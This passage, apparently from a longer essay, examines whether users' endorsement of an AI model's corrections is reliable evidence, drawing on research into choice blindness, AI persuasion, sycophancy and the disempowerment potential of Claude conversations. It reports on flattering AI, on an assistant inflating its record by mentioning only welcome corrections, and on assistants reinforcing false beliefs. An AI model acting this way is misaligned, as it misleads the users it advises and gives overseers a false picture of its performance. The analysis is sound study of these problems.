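Suppose a manager scores job applicants, and an assistant tells her she has been marking down the older ones. She agrees that this would be wrong and has seen other managers do it, but says she doesn't. Under the test as it stands, her answer would count as rejecting the correction. But she fully accepts the standard and disputes only that she has broken it, so this is not an intentional violation.

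This kind of disagreement did not arise with Allais's gambles, because the person could see both of their answers and anyone could see that they conflicted. No single score can show that the manager is biased against older applicants, since each has some other possible explanation. The evidence is the pattern across many scores, which she has never seen laid out. When she looks inward for signs of prejudice, she probably won't find any, and she may sincerely take that as proof that she is unbiased.

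### Seeing one's own decisions in an algorithm

Celiktutan, Cadario and Morewedge (2024), in *People see more of their biases in algorithms*, used algorithms to show people their own biases from the outside. Participants made ratings that could be influenced by relevant attributes, such as user reviews, and irrelevant ones, such as race. They saw more bias in the ratings of an algorithm trained on their decisions than in the decisions themselves, and this difference was greatest for people with the largest blind spots. Participants were also more likely to correct ratings they attributed to an algorithm.

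Several checks count against the explanation that people distrust algorithms and expect them to be racist. Boston University's *Algorithms help people see and correct their biases, study shows* reports that people detected bias in algorithms trained on their own decisions about as well as they detected it in other people. They were also no more likely to think that defensible attributes had influenced the algorithm than that those attributes had influenced them, so they were not just seeing more influence from every attribute. People seem to judge themselves differently from how they judge algorithms and other people.

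In some versions of the experiment, the researchers showed people their own ratings but told them an algorithm had made them. People still saw more bias in these ratings than when the ratings were labeled as their own. The ratings were the same, so only the label can have changed the judgment. By Ludwig and colleagues' stability measure, these people had not reached a settled view of their own ratings. The difference remained when people were offered a cash bonus for matching another participant's judgment of the same decisions, which suggests that they were not simply protecting their reputations.

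This could be a fairer way to ask for endorsement, because people apply the standard they use for others before they know they are judging their own record. An assistant could train a small model on the manager's past scores and show her how it would score some new applicants. If she says the model is too hard on the older applicants, the assistant can explain that it learned this from her own scores.

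The assistant would have to do this without the deception, so the manager should know from the start that it is building a model from her scores. Knowing this might weaken the effect, since she may defend the model as she would defend herself. Morewedge, one of the researchers, says the work is at an early stage (*How the bias in algorithms can help us spot our own*, Advanced Science News).

The method also suits some biases better than others. It works well when race has affected people's ratings, because most people who learn this will want to remove its influence. Showing a user a model that chooses $23 for certain over an 80% chance of $30 would be less useful. The model would copy her caution without her reasons for it, such as how much she would hate to end up with nothing, and from the outside her preference might look like timidity. People may judge themselves too leniently, but they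 know things about their own decisions that an observer doesn't.

A person may therefore correct a model without accepting the same correction to her own decisions. The manager might raise the model's scores for older applicants, then refuse to change her own scores when she learns that they follow the same pattern. She may say that the job involves lifting heavy boxes and that she was worried about injuries. This could be an excuse she has just thought of, or a real concern that the model had no information about. The assistant can look for evidence by checking whether she also marks down older applicants for desk jobs.

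## Can the questioner produce the endorsement?

If the manager had agreed to change her own scores, her agreement would have been evidence of a mistake only if she would have refused a bad correction. Suppose an assistant thinks there is an even chance that a user would disown some choice after fair reflection. It proposes a correction, and she says yes. By the rules of probability,

(odds of a mistake after the yes) = (odds before) × P(yes | mistake) / P(yes | no mistake).

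Suppose the odds are even that a user would endorse a correction on fair reflection. If users accept 90% of the corrections they would endorse and 10% of the rest, a user's yes raises the odds to 9 to 1. If they accept 90% of both, the odds stay even, and the yes shows only that users tend to agree. The person asking can raise the 10% acceptance rate for corrections users wouldn't endorse in several ways, often without meaning to.

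### Defending a choice one never made

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked which face they found more attractive. After some of the choices, the experimenter slid the chosen photograph across the table and asked for reasons. For three of the 15 pairs, he used a hidden card to hand over the other photograph. People noticed 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Including everyone who claimed afterwards to have noticed raises the figure to at most 26%.

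The rest explained a choice they had not made. Some cited features that only the rejected face had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde. Independent raters found these explanations as detailed, emotional and confident as explanations of real choices. Johansson and colleagues called the effect choice blindness.

The effect also occurs with moral opinions, which most people care about more than which of two strangers is prettier. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, stopped 160 people in a park and had them rate 12 moral statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). When people turned back to the first page, a slip of paper had peeled away and exposed reversed versions of some statements. Someone who had agreed that large-scale government monitoring of e-mail should be forbidden now seemed to have agreed that it should be permitted.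 Each person read out and explained three answers, two of which the researchers had reversed.

Sixty-nine percent of participants accepted at least one reversal, and 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once. People with extreme opinions on a statement were more likely to notice when it had been reversed, but they still missed almost a third of the reversals. Those who described their moral convictions as strong were no more likely than others to notice.

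These people might have returned to their old opinions later. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) tested this in two experiments with 372 people in all, reported in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*. Participants gave their political opinions on a tablet, which then moved two of the answers to the other side of the scale. Participants corrected about half of these changes. When they answered the same questions again a few minutes later, their opinions had shifted about 12 points out of 100 toward the false answers, compared with questions the tablet had left alone. About a week later, the difference was roughly 5 points in one experiment and 7 in the other.

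Those averages include people who had caught the change. When people had accepted it, 41% of their answers in the first experiment and 47% in the second were still on the wrong side of the scale after a week, compared with 12% and 17% for unaltered questions. This comparison probably exaggerates the effect, because people who accepted a change had been less sure of their opinion to begin with. The effect may also depend on the subject. Strandberg and colleagues report that *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) found that swapping faces changed people's preferences at first but not a week later.

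Half of Strandberg and colleagues' participants had to explain each answer aloud, and the others only had to confirm it. Among people who accepted a false answer, explaining it moved their opinions about 10 points further than confirming it did. Those who had to explain also caught slightly more of the changes, though that difference could be due to chance. So asking for reasons may help some people notice that an assistant has misdescribed them, but it makes the false description more convincing to those who don't notice.

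Suppose an assistant tells the airline president, "You have always put profit ahead of pride, so what you really want is to stop." If she has never said that she puts profit first, the assistant is presenting a guess as a fact about her. She may come to believe it and find her own reasons for it. Her agreement would then be poor evidence that she had wanted to stop. The robot that tells its teacher "I don't think the laptop matters to you" has a milder form of the same problem, since it relies on the teacher to catch a wrong guess.

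If an assistant's guesses about its users are right 80 times in 100, and users accept every right guess and half of the wrong ones, they will accept 90 guesses, 10 of them wrong. The guesses they accept are therefore 89% reliable, only slightly better than the 80% for all guesses. Real users may do better, because the Swedish researchers altered a record that people had good reason to trust, and users should be more suspicious of a guess that the assistant labels as a guess. An assistant can encourage that suspicion by saying what its guess is based on ("your last three budgets"), or by quoting the president's own words with the date. Better still, it can ask her what she wants before it offers a guess.

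### Reasons that are easy to give

Even if an assistant suggests nothing, asking a user why she prefers one option can change her answer. In *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) showed 43 women at the University of Virginia five posters, of which one was a Monet, one was a Van Gogh and three were humorous. About half of the women wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, while the others wrote about their studies and career plans. Each then privately picked a poster to take home. The Monet or the Van Gogh was chosen by 20 of the 21 women who had not given reasons, compared with 14 of the 22 who had.

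About three and a half weeks later, a researcher telephoned the women and asked, for example, whether they had hung the poster up and how much money they would want for it. Women who had given reasons were about half a standard deviation less satisfied. Wilson and colleagues think this is because it is easier to say what is nice about a funny cat than about a Monet. The women listed about twice as many good points as bad for the humorous posters, then rated the posters to match their lists. Their usual tastes presumably returned once the lists had faded from memory.

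This explanation does not account well for the women who gave reasons but still chose a painting. They were also less satisfied than the comparison group, although they had no obvious cause for regret. The experiment was also small, and only six women who chose a humorous poster after giving reasons answered the follow-up questions. That is too few to show that the change of poster made them unhappy.

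Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, similarly found that students who analysed why they liked various strawberry jams agreed less with expert ratings than students who did not. Choices of college courses showed a similar pattern. Wilson and colleagues admit that disagreeing with an expert about jam is harmless, which is a good reason to measure people's own satisfaction instead. They also mention a study in which analysing reasons four times changed people's attitudes about as much as doing it once, so more reflection of the same kind may not solve the problem.

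The danger for an assistant is that people often find it easiest to give reasons based on prices, times and probabilities, which the textbook standards also use. A user choosing between two flats can easily say that one is $150 a month cheaper and ten minutes closer to work, but she may struggle to say why the other felt like home. If the assistant asks her to justify preferring the more expensive flat, she may talk herself out of it, and the assistant will record that she disowned a mistake.

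Wilson and colleagues do not advise people to stop thinking about their reasons. They expect it to cause little trouble when people are judging something like a can opener, where the reasons they can state are probably the real ones. They also cite evidence that attending to feelings without explaining them does not disrupt people's attitudes in this way. So an assistant could ask a user for her reasons when she is choosing a phone contract, but when she is choosing a flat, ask only how she feels in each one after a second visit.

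### Persuasion in the open

An assistant that thinks a user has made a mistake will normally explain why. This is hard to object to, and reflective endorsement would mean little without the explanation. But AI models are now so good at arguing that people may agree with a correction more because the model argued well than because the correction is right.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several leading models with human persuaders, including professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of whom were world champions. People rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with a persuader, then rated it again. The table shows how much their ratings changed compared with those of people who chatted about something unrelated.

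| Persuader | Words per reply | Seconds per reply | Points moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 | 8 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 | 10 |
| AI held to human length and speed | 55 | 92 | 10 |
| AI without those limits | 294 | Under 1 | 13 |

The AI's advantage disappeared when it had to write as briefly and slowly as a person. The advantage seems to come from the quantity of information, since the unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the restricted AI about 12. The more claims a persuader made, the more people's views shifted, whether or not the claims were true. People's sense that their partner had "lied or made things up" was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were false (a correlation of 0.05).

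The effect extended beyond ratings on a scale to donations. In another of the experiments, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with people who had chatted about something else, those who talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more, and those who talked to a professional canvasser gave about 7 pence more.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) found that open argument by a chatbot changed people's views far more than hidden persuasion did, which suggests that open argument is the greater threat to honest endorsement. They built a chatbot and had 3,160 American voters use it for ordinary tasks. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. This moved support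 by about 1 percentage point, an estimate that could easily be zero, although a more sensitive measure did show a small effect. Other participants had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view, and this moved support by 21 points.

Covert argument did badly partly because it was rare. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of its conversations with this group, and 40% of the group never saw it mentioned. When the chatbot did bring it up, it typically wrote 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. The researchers also measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, while most of the covert remarks were days or weeks old. Velez and colleagues conclude that chatbots are very persuasive once a persuasive conversation begins, but that such conversations are rare in everyday use. That rarity is less reassuring for corrections,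 because a user who asks for help with a decision has already begun the conversation.

The people in the open conversation could tell that the chatbot was trying to persuade them. They rated this as far more likely than people who had discussed the autumn did, but they still changed their minds. An assistant that admits it wants to change a user's mind deserves credit for honesty, but it can't assume that admitting this makes her agreement more reliable.

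The open chatbot always argued against the view of the person it was talking to. It moved supporters of basic income away from the policy and opponents towards it, so people's answers depended partly on which case they heard. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) describes experiments in four countries in which chatbots also moved voters in either direction, often by 10 points or more.

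Suppose 40% of users would agree, after fair reflection, that they should abandon a certain kind of project, and an assistant's argument raises this to 61%. About a third of the people who endorse the correction would then be doing so only because of the argument. Some of them may have learned something true and important, which fair reflection ought to include. Others may have given in to a long list of claims they couldn't check. The assistant can't tell the two groups apart by their endorsement alone. The 21-point figure is for a policy that most Americans have thought little about, and people are probably harder to move about their own work or money, but that is no reason to assume the effect there is zero.

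### Flattery

An assistant can also avoid hearing "no" by never mentioning the mistake. Sycophancy is the tendency of AI systems to tell users what they want to hear. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng and colleagues had people consult either a flattering or a less flattering AI about conflicts with other people. Those who used the flattering one became less willing to try to repair the conflict. Yet they rated its answers better, trusted it more and said they were more likely to use it again.

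The flattering AI was less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view, and Cheng and colleagues suggest that this may be why its users were less willing to make amends. If so, these users had not heard the consideration most likely to make them want a correction, so their reluctance to make amends was not a rejection of one.

A company that trains its assistant on users' ratings may teach it to behave like this. Velez and colleagues took 437 opening messages from their covert conversations and had the chatbot answer them again, this time arguing openly. They scored both sets with a program that predicts which answers users will like, and the covert replies scored clearly higher. Training for approval would therefore tend to discourage an assistant from arguing with its users, even when they are wrong.

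It would also make the assistant's record look better than it is. Suppose users make 100 mistakes and the assistant mentions only the 20 they will be happiest to hear about. If they accept 19 of those corrections, it can report that users endorse 95% of what it proposes, without mentioning the other 80 mistakes. Even the accepted corrections are suspect when they are flattering. A user who hears that her only mistake was being too modest about her salary will probably agree, whether or not it is true.

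So we can learn little about an assistant from its acceptance rate unless we also know what it left out. Developers could find out by giving it test cases with known mistakes, some of them embarrassing, and counting how many of the mistakes it points out.

### Asking fairly

In *A comment on "Algorithms as a Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium"*, Nagaraj (2025) agrees with Ludwig and colleagues that AI could help people reflect, but warns that it may flatter them or sound so authoritative that they stop thinking. He mentions three possible safeguards: prompts that contradict one another, explanations that dissent from the main advice, and displays of uncertainty.

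Nagaraj's own demonstration shows how easily the questioning can become lopsided. He had two AI agents act as car buyers and built one to be biased toward a luxury car that did not suit its values. Whenever an agent chose the luxury car, the program reminded it to reflect on its values and choose again, but an agent that chose the practical car got no reminder. The reminder overcame the built-in bias, and Nagaraj found this encouraging, though he called the exercise imperfect.

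With real people, a reminder like this would produce apparent corrections even if nobody had made a mistake. Suppose 50 buyers choose the luxury car, 50 choose the practical one, and a fifth of people switch whenever they are asked to reconsider. If the assistant asks only the luxury buyers, ten of them switch to the practical car and nobody switches the other way. The assistant should sometimes ask people to reconsider choices it approves of, as Benjamin and colleagues did when they asked students about answers that were already consistent.

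Giving arguments for both sides is a natural remedy for one-sided persuasion, and the Osnabrück economists' results show how much can depend on which side people hear. But the assistant would normally write both arguments, and it could make one weak without anyone noticing. Equal length and an equal number of claims would help, since quantity seems to account for much of the persuasive effect. Limiting both would also help, although the restricted AI still moved people by about 10 points. A developer could also randomize the order and treat an answer that depends on it as unsettled. Where one side is wrong, as with the gambler's fallacy, presenting two equal cases would mislead people.

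Nielsen and Rehbeck's control rules suggest another check, which is to propose some deliberately bad corrections and see how many people accept them. If 80% accept the real correction and 30% accept a bad one, one can estimate the share g who really endorse the real one. Assume that these people always say yes, and that everyone else says yes as readily as people do to a bad correction. Then

0.80 = g + (1 − g) × 0.30,

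which gives g = 0.50 / 0.70, or about 71%. This is the most direct way to measure how often people say yes when they shouldn't.

The bad corrections must sound plausible, though, and the assistant must argue for them as skilfully as for the real one. If they are absurd, people will reject them easily and the estimate of g will be too high. Bad corrections could also do harm, given that Strandberg and colleagues' participants had not fully recovered from a false answer after a week. Developers should therefore try this on consenting volunteers, with nothing important at stake, and tell them the truth straight afterwards. The result would describe a group of users but would not show whether any one of them had agreed sincerely.

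A different system could ask whether the user endorses the correction, so that she feels less pressure to be polite to the system that proposed it. But people can endorse views they don't hold even without that pressure. The researchers in the park had no stake in anyone's moral opinions and didn't argue for any view, and half of their participants still defended views they did not hold. A neutral questioner also can't undo a false premise or a one-sided argument that the user has already absorbed. The second system would be more useful if it asked her what she wanted, and recorded her answer, before the other system argued for the correction. Ideally, it would come from a different developer, because two systems with the same training may make the same errors.

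Delay filters out some persuasion, but slowly. Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that praised it, and about 60% of the effect remained three weeks later. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 when they contacted people again five to ten months after their conversations. Waiting overnight would probably remove very little of the effect, and few decisions can wait half a year.

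A change of heart after a delay doesn't prove that the earlier agreement was false. People forget good arguments as well as bad ones, so the user may no longer remember why she agreed. When the assistant asks again, it should show her a short record of the case for each option. Waiting a few weeks and asking again seems well worth the trouble for a pension or a house, but not for a phone contract.

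As a final check, a developer could test whether people accept a correction more readily when the argument for it is sound. The developer could give some volunteers a sound argument and others an unsound one of the same length, then compare how many agree. There is some hope that soundness matters, because the conversations that reduced belief in conspiracy theories stopped working when the AI could not use counterevidence. But most of the students who read two arguments about Linda preferred the invalid one, and Hackenburg and colleagues' participants could hardly tell true claims from false ones.

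People may therefore be fairly good at noticing when an argument lacks evidence but rather bad at noticing when its evidence is wrong. If so, someone other than the user has to check the assistant's facts before her agreement counts, because she can't be expected to verify 37 claims in 15 minutes.

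## Where reflection gives no usable verdict

Fair questions and checked facts make a user's answer more reliable, but she may still have no answer, or have one that shouldn't settle the matter. For example, Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants often kept both a rule and a choice that broke it, so those choices were neither mistakes nor intentional violations.

### Keeping both the rule and the choice

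Suppose a woman agrees that a dollar is worth the same wherever it comes from. She would never take $600 out of her salary for a weekend away, but she plans to spend a $600 tax refund on one. When her AI assistant points out the inconsistency, she says the rule is right but she is going anyway.

She may be confused, because she accepted the rule without seeing that it covers her refund. She may be indifferent, because the weekend and the savings are worth about the same to her. Or she may be torn, because she believes in the rule but also thinks people should enjoy a windfall.

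| Reading | How to check | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|---|
| Confusion | Ask her to apply the rule to a new example | Explain the rule again and repeat the question |
| Indifference | Make one option slightly better and see if that decides it | Leave her alone, since neither choice is an error |
| Conflict | Make one option slightly better and see if she still hesitates | Describe what each choice would cost her and let her decide |

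If she valued the two options equally and the bank offered her $20 to save the refund, she should take the $20. If she were torn between thrift and enjoyment, she would probably still be torn after the offer, and $40 might not settle it either. This check is imperfect because someone who is merely tired may not think again for $20.

On Goodman's account, a particular judgment can overturn a rule as well as the reverse, so a supporter of reflective endorsement can't argue that the rule should win just because she accepted it calmly and it covers many cases. Her wish to treat all dollars alike is only one of her wishes, and she may have learned from the refund that she holds it less firmly than she thought. A supporter could better reply that reflection can narrow the options without choosing between them. If she can't decide between the weekend and the savings but is sure she doesn't want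 to spend the money on lottery tickets, the assistant can at least rule out the tickets.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose limits on how an AI system may change the people who use it. They describe preferences as layered, from passing wants through practical goals to identity and values, and would limit how much conflict a system may cause between the layers. For example, someone may take on more work to support her family and then find that it undermines her family life. Limiting the conflict a system causes seems sensible, but making less conflict its goal seems dangerous, because the system could achieve that by teaching her to care less about her family.

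When a person's preferences conflict, or the system is unsure what they are, Kanwal and Tran think the system should keep her options open. The assistant could put the refund in an account that she can empty at any time. That works only until the hotel's offer expires, because leaving the money in the account past that point has the same effect as choosing to save.

### Endorsed now, regretted later

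A person can have a clear answer today and the opposite answer in thirty years. Nagaraj raises this against Ludwig and colleagues, for whom a considered choice depends only on what someone could feasibly have known at the time. He complains that they exclude the problem "by definition", and describes a seventy-year-old who realises that a choice that passed the test of reflection "didn't survive time and experience".

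Nagaraj illustrates his own standard with his family's first car, which he helped his father choose as a boy. They used a magazine's tool that combined scores for things like comfort and fuel efficiency with weights the reader picked. He thinks the car, a Maruti, was a good choice partly because they would have chosen it again after living with it.

Ludwig and colleagues are right about some regrets. If a flood that nobody could have predicted ruins a couple's new house, they will wish they had bought a different one, but they made no error. If we judged decisions using information that came later, we could not distinguish a bad decision from bad luck. An assistant also couldn't apply that standard while the couple were choosing a house.

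Many regrets are predictable, though. Suppose that 70 of every 100 people who accept a two-hour commute wish five years later that they hadn't. An assistant could tell someone this before she decides, and a careful person would take it into account. Much of Nagaraj's objection therefore fits within the definition he criticises. The difficult regrets come from changed values, as when a man gives up music for law at 25, is content for decades, and at 70 wishes he had been a pianist. The older man has lived through the consequences, but he no longer wants what he wanted at 25, and it is unclear why either judgment should override the other.

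Nagaraj asks for a rule that balances respect for endorsed choices against limited grounds for intervening, but he does not supply one. He also notes that people tend to value outcomes more, and regret them less, when the decision was their own. If two investors lost the same amount on the same shares, the one who followed an assistant's advice might regret it more than the one who decided for herself. A correction could therefore improve a person's choice but leave her less happy with it.

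### Letting the final self decide

Kanwal and Tran take the later point of view that Ludwig and colleagues exclude. They write θ_T for a person's preferences at the end of some period, τ for everything that happened during it, and D(τ; θ_T) for how dissatisfied she then is with what happened. A system meets their condition of reflective endorsement if

D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε,

where ε is the amount of dissatisfaction they are willing to tolerate. Dissatisfaction is high if, looking back, she would prefer some change that was readily available.

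Reflective endorsement is hard to use as a test when the system may have shaped θ_T. Suppose a man rates his interest in long novels at 70 out of 100 and starts using a video app that shows him shorter and shorter clips. A year later his interest has fallen to 20, and he says he enjoyed the year and would change nothing. The app meets the condition, but only because it helped change him into someone who approves of it.

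Kanwal and Tran see this danger and add a separate limit on influence. They compare a person's preferences with those he would have had under some baseline, and cap the difference at each moment and in total. If the man's interest in novels would have fallen to 65 without the app, the app has moved it by 45 points, which a strict cap would forbid.

Kanwal and Tran suggest that the right baseline for an educational system may be a human tutor, since a good teacher might change a pupil's interest in mathematics just as much. They also concede that it is not enough to compare a person with how he would have been without the system when his existing preferences reflect addiction, discrimination or violence. An assistant that helps a compulsive gambler lose interest in betting should not fail just because it changed him a lot. But someone has to judge whether the change is an improvement, and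 the gambler's final approval can't settle that if he would have approved of whatever he became.

Reflective endorsement can't decide between two choices when both fail the test or both pass. In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist describes a person who knows that she will prefer to be single if she marries and to be married if she stays single, so both choices fail. Conversely, a couple may know that they would be glad of their children if they had them and glad of their freedom if they didn't, so both choices pass.

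Bykvist's chooser could compare how strong her feelings would be under each option. If she would be slightly wistful as a wife and desperately lonely on her own, she has a good reason to marry. The comparison becomes much harder if marriage would change what she cares about, because her two future selves would then measure their regret by different standards.

The verdict can also depend on when people are asked. New parents might give one answer after three sleepless months and another after twenty years. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that their condition depends on when the period ends, and suggest that it could require endorsement over a stretch of time instead. That would reduce the influence of a bad week, but someone would still have to choose the stretch.

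### Approval and regret in real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied how people can approve of something and later regret it. They used AI classifiers to examine 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from about a week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgments that were not really their own, or act in ways that did not fit their values. They called this "disempowerment potential" because they usually couldn't see whether harm followed.

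Severe potential of each kind appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

The researchers studied approval using more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The table compares the share of thumbs up with the average for all rated conversations.

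| What the classifiers found | Approval |
|---|---|
| Moderate or severe potential of any of the three kinds | Above average |
| Signs that the user had adopted a false belief | Above average |
| Signs that the user had made a value judgment that was not her own | Well below average |
| Signs that the user had acted against her own values | Well below average |

In one group of about 50 cases, users sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached them on. Many regretted it immediately, and said the words did not feel like theirs or that they should have trusted their intuition. In another group of about 50, users came to believe elaborate conspiracy theories and other distortions. Some ended relationships or lost money as a result, but most still held these beliefs.

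The low approval in the last two rows is partly circular, because the classifiers often recognised those cases by the user's regret. The high approval from people who had adopted false beliefs is more informative, because it suggests that an assistant that waits for complaints will hear about a badly judged message but not about a conspiracy theory. Those users had not reflectively endorsed their beliefs, since they had not seen the relevant facts, but the assistant could not tell this from a thumbs up.

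These data can't show that users prefer to be disempowered. Someone who asks for a finished message and gets one has good reason to be pleased, and most such messages probably do no harm. Each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more cautious reply. Sharma and colleagues also didn't follow users over time, so they would have missed someone who felt regret a month later and never mentioned it to Claude.

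Training on predicted approval does not seem to solve the problem. Sharma and colleagues selected among replies to 360 invented prompts using a model that Anthropic had trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless replies. This did not substantially change the share of disempowering replies.

### Asking a better-informed self

If a user has too little time or knowledge to reflect well, an assistant could try to work out what she would want if she knew more. For example, if she reaches for a glass of bleach thinking it is water, the assistant doesn't need a long discussion of her values to infer that she wouldn't want to drink it. Philosophers have built general theories on cases like this. Full information accounts roughly equate a person's good with what she would choose for herself if she fully understood her situation and the lives open to her.

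Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that this approach is "unworkable". A forum post co-written by crazy88 sets out four of his objections. The first is that people's outlooks change, so each person has many better-informed selves, one for every moment of her life, and they may give conflicting advice. Choosing one of these selves seems arbitrary, and combining their advice requires a way to weigh them against each other.

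The next two objections concern experience. Perhaps nobody can judge certain lives without living them, but living one may leave a person unable to judge another fairly. She could live the lives in turn, forgetting each before starting the next, and recover all the memories at the end. But she might then see those lives quite differently from how she saw them at the time, or the process might drive her mad. The last objection is that a version of her used to perfection might see her ordinary life as we would see life after severe brain damage, and advise her that she would be better off dead.

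In 1995 the philosopher Connie Rosati added two objections, which Norlin (1995) explains in a review. In one example, a woman freely tells her friends about their faults. Her ideal advisor needs empathy to understand how this makes them feel, and so will probably want her to stop. If she lacks empathy, she may not care what the advisor wants. Norlin compares her to someone who hates chocolate and is told to order chocolate pie because an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of himself would like it.

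Rosati also objects that the advisor may not be a coherent person. To compare a life of sympathetic attention to others with a life of stubborn insensitivity to them, the advisor would have to appreciate each as the person living it would. An advisor that could do this might have no personality of its own on which to base a preference.

Two better-informed versions of the same person could know exactly the same facts and still disagree because they learned them in a different order. Suppose one version of the airline president spends ten years with her engineers and then ten with the pensioners who own the airline's shares, while another meets the pensioners first. Each version's loyalty to the first group may affect how she judges what the second tells her. We could let the actual president choose the order, but she may have no view about it. If we ask which order a better-informed president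 would choose, we first have to choose an order in which to inform her.

Norlin replies that Rosati's arguments apply only to full information. An advisor who knew no more than the woman could come to know would still be recognisably her. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, adds that a person's ideals are part of what motivates her. So the tactless woman may lack empathy and still want to be a kinder friend, which gives her a reason to listen. Sarch (2010) goes further and rejects the view that something can be good for a person only if she can care about it, arguing that none of Rosati's five arguments for it succeeds. Even if he is right, this does not help an assistant that relies on endorsement, because the woman would never endorse a good she could not care about.

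Sobel later defended idealisation against a different objection, that it has no good rationale. The philosopher David Enoch had pointed out that we put a new battery in a watch because there is a correct time for it to show. If the watch's reading made it that time, we would have no such reason. Similarly, if a person's desires make things good for her, it is unclear why anyone should improve the desires first. Sobel replies in *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009) that the purpose is to give her a more accurate idea of what she is choosing. In a careful ice-cream tasting, people might cleanse their palates between flavours and vary the order, without assuming that any flavour is best apart from how much the taster likes it. This rationale gives an assistant good reason to let a user try both flats before she signs a lease, but it doesn't settle which of her possible selves the assistant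 should consult about the course of her life.

The post co-written by crazy88 suggests that an AI may not need a definition of what is good for someone, only reasonable evidence about it. Building on an idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, it describes a hypothetical simulation of many versions of a person, with different starting points and paths, in which some of the versions vote and trade with one another. But according to the post, the choice of voters matters. If most paths led to insanity, for example, random selection would produce "a vote by the mad".

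No existing assistant can run such a parliament. A language model could guess at the result, but its guesses would repeat any errors in its picture of the person. Disagreement among the possible selves is harmless if all the plausible ones agree, as they would about the bleach. They may never agree about the radar-proof plane, and it is hard to see why a majority of the president's possible selves should overrule the actual president.

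### Endorsing a wrong

Suppose the manager who marks down older job applicants sees the pattern in her scores, hears the arguments, thinks about them for a month and decides that she simply prefers young colleagues. By the definitions used so far, her choice is an intentional violation, just like keeping Gamble 4 after studying Savage's table. But it would be absurd for an assistant to respect the two choices equally.

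A person's endorsement has authority over her own gamble because her aims set the standard, she knows them better than anyone else, and she bears the loss if she is wrong. When she scores job applicants, their interests also count, she knows little about them, and the applicants miss out on the job if she is wrong. They could reflect for as long as she does and reject her scores. If their endorsement matters as much as hers, the test then gives no usable verdict.

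Endorsement carries little weight on factual claims for a different reason. If the manager says that older people take longer to learn the company's software, neither her aims nor her month of reflection affects whether she is right. The assistant can check the training records. Kanwal and Tran would forbid a system from worsening factual errors that shape people's preferences, and would sometimes let it reduce those errors, but they say this does not extend to moral disagreement. If the manager admits that older people learn just as quickly and still doesn't want them, there is no factual error left to correct. To oppose her, the assistant needs another reason, such as the applicants' rights or the law.

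Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, vary the standard for alignment according to whom a system affects. If a personal AI assistant can significantly affect only its user, they think there may be nothing wrong with aligning it to her preferences. They would not let one person's whims govern a system that could shape humanity's whole future. For cases in between, such as an AI that acts for a company, they suggest combining the preferences of those with a stake in the outcome. They also point out that a sadist may be quite content with his desires after long reflection.

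A defender of reflective endorsement could reply that fair reflection would include learning where a view came from. Dale and Saad describe someone who believes that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discovers that a pill gave her the belief. The discovery removes her reason for holding the belief, though it doesn't show that the belief is false. If the manager realised that her dislike of older colleagues began with one unpleasant boss, she might give it up. But she might answer that all her preferences came from somewhere, including the ones the assistant approves of.

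Another reply is to require endorsement from everyone the choice affects. This can work when they have a common interest. The manager and the applicants might all accept a practical test, marked without names or ages, because it would find people who can do the job. But agreement will often be impossible, and if everyone had a veto, no one could be hired in those cases.

Few important choices affect only one person. The airline president's $1 million belongs to the company. Shareholders lose money if the plane fails, and engineers may lose their jobs if she cancels it. Her endorsement counts because the company appointed her to decide, and only within the limits it set. The gambler's endorsement counts for less when he is betting his family's rent money.

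Personal advice affects others too. Sharma and colleagues found conversations in which Claude called users' partners toxic, narcissistic or abusive, and users accepted these verdicts without thinking them through for themselves. A user who endorses such a verdict may end her relationship, which she is entitled to do for any reason. But her partner had no chance to reply, and her endorsement isn't evidence that the description was accurate. If what she describes suggests that she is in danger, the assistant should put her safety first. Otherwise, it should say that it has heard only one side.

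The manager's lack of authority over the applicants does not give that authority to her assistant. The assistant can refuse to rank them her way and tell her why. If it secretly changed her scores instead, the applicants would still be judged in a way they could not question.

### People who cannot reflect in time, or at all

Sometimes there is no time to ask whether a person would endorse being interfered with. Mill would let a passer-by seize a man about to cross a damaged bridge if there was no time to warn him, because the man does not want to fall into the river. Afterwards, the man can endorse the interference or explain that he knew about the damage. Sharma and colleagues make a similar exception for users in acute crisis, whose immediate safety they think should come before empowerment. Such cases are not very rare. About one in 300 of the conversations they studied showed signs of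 severe vulnerability, a category that includes acute crises and imminent danger.

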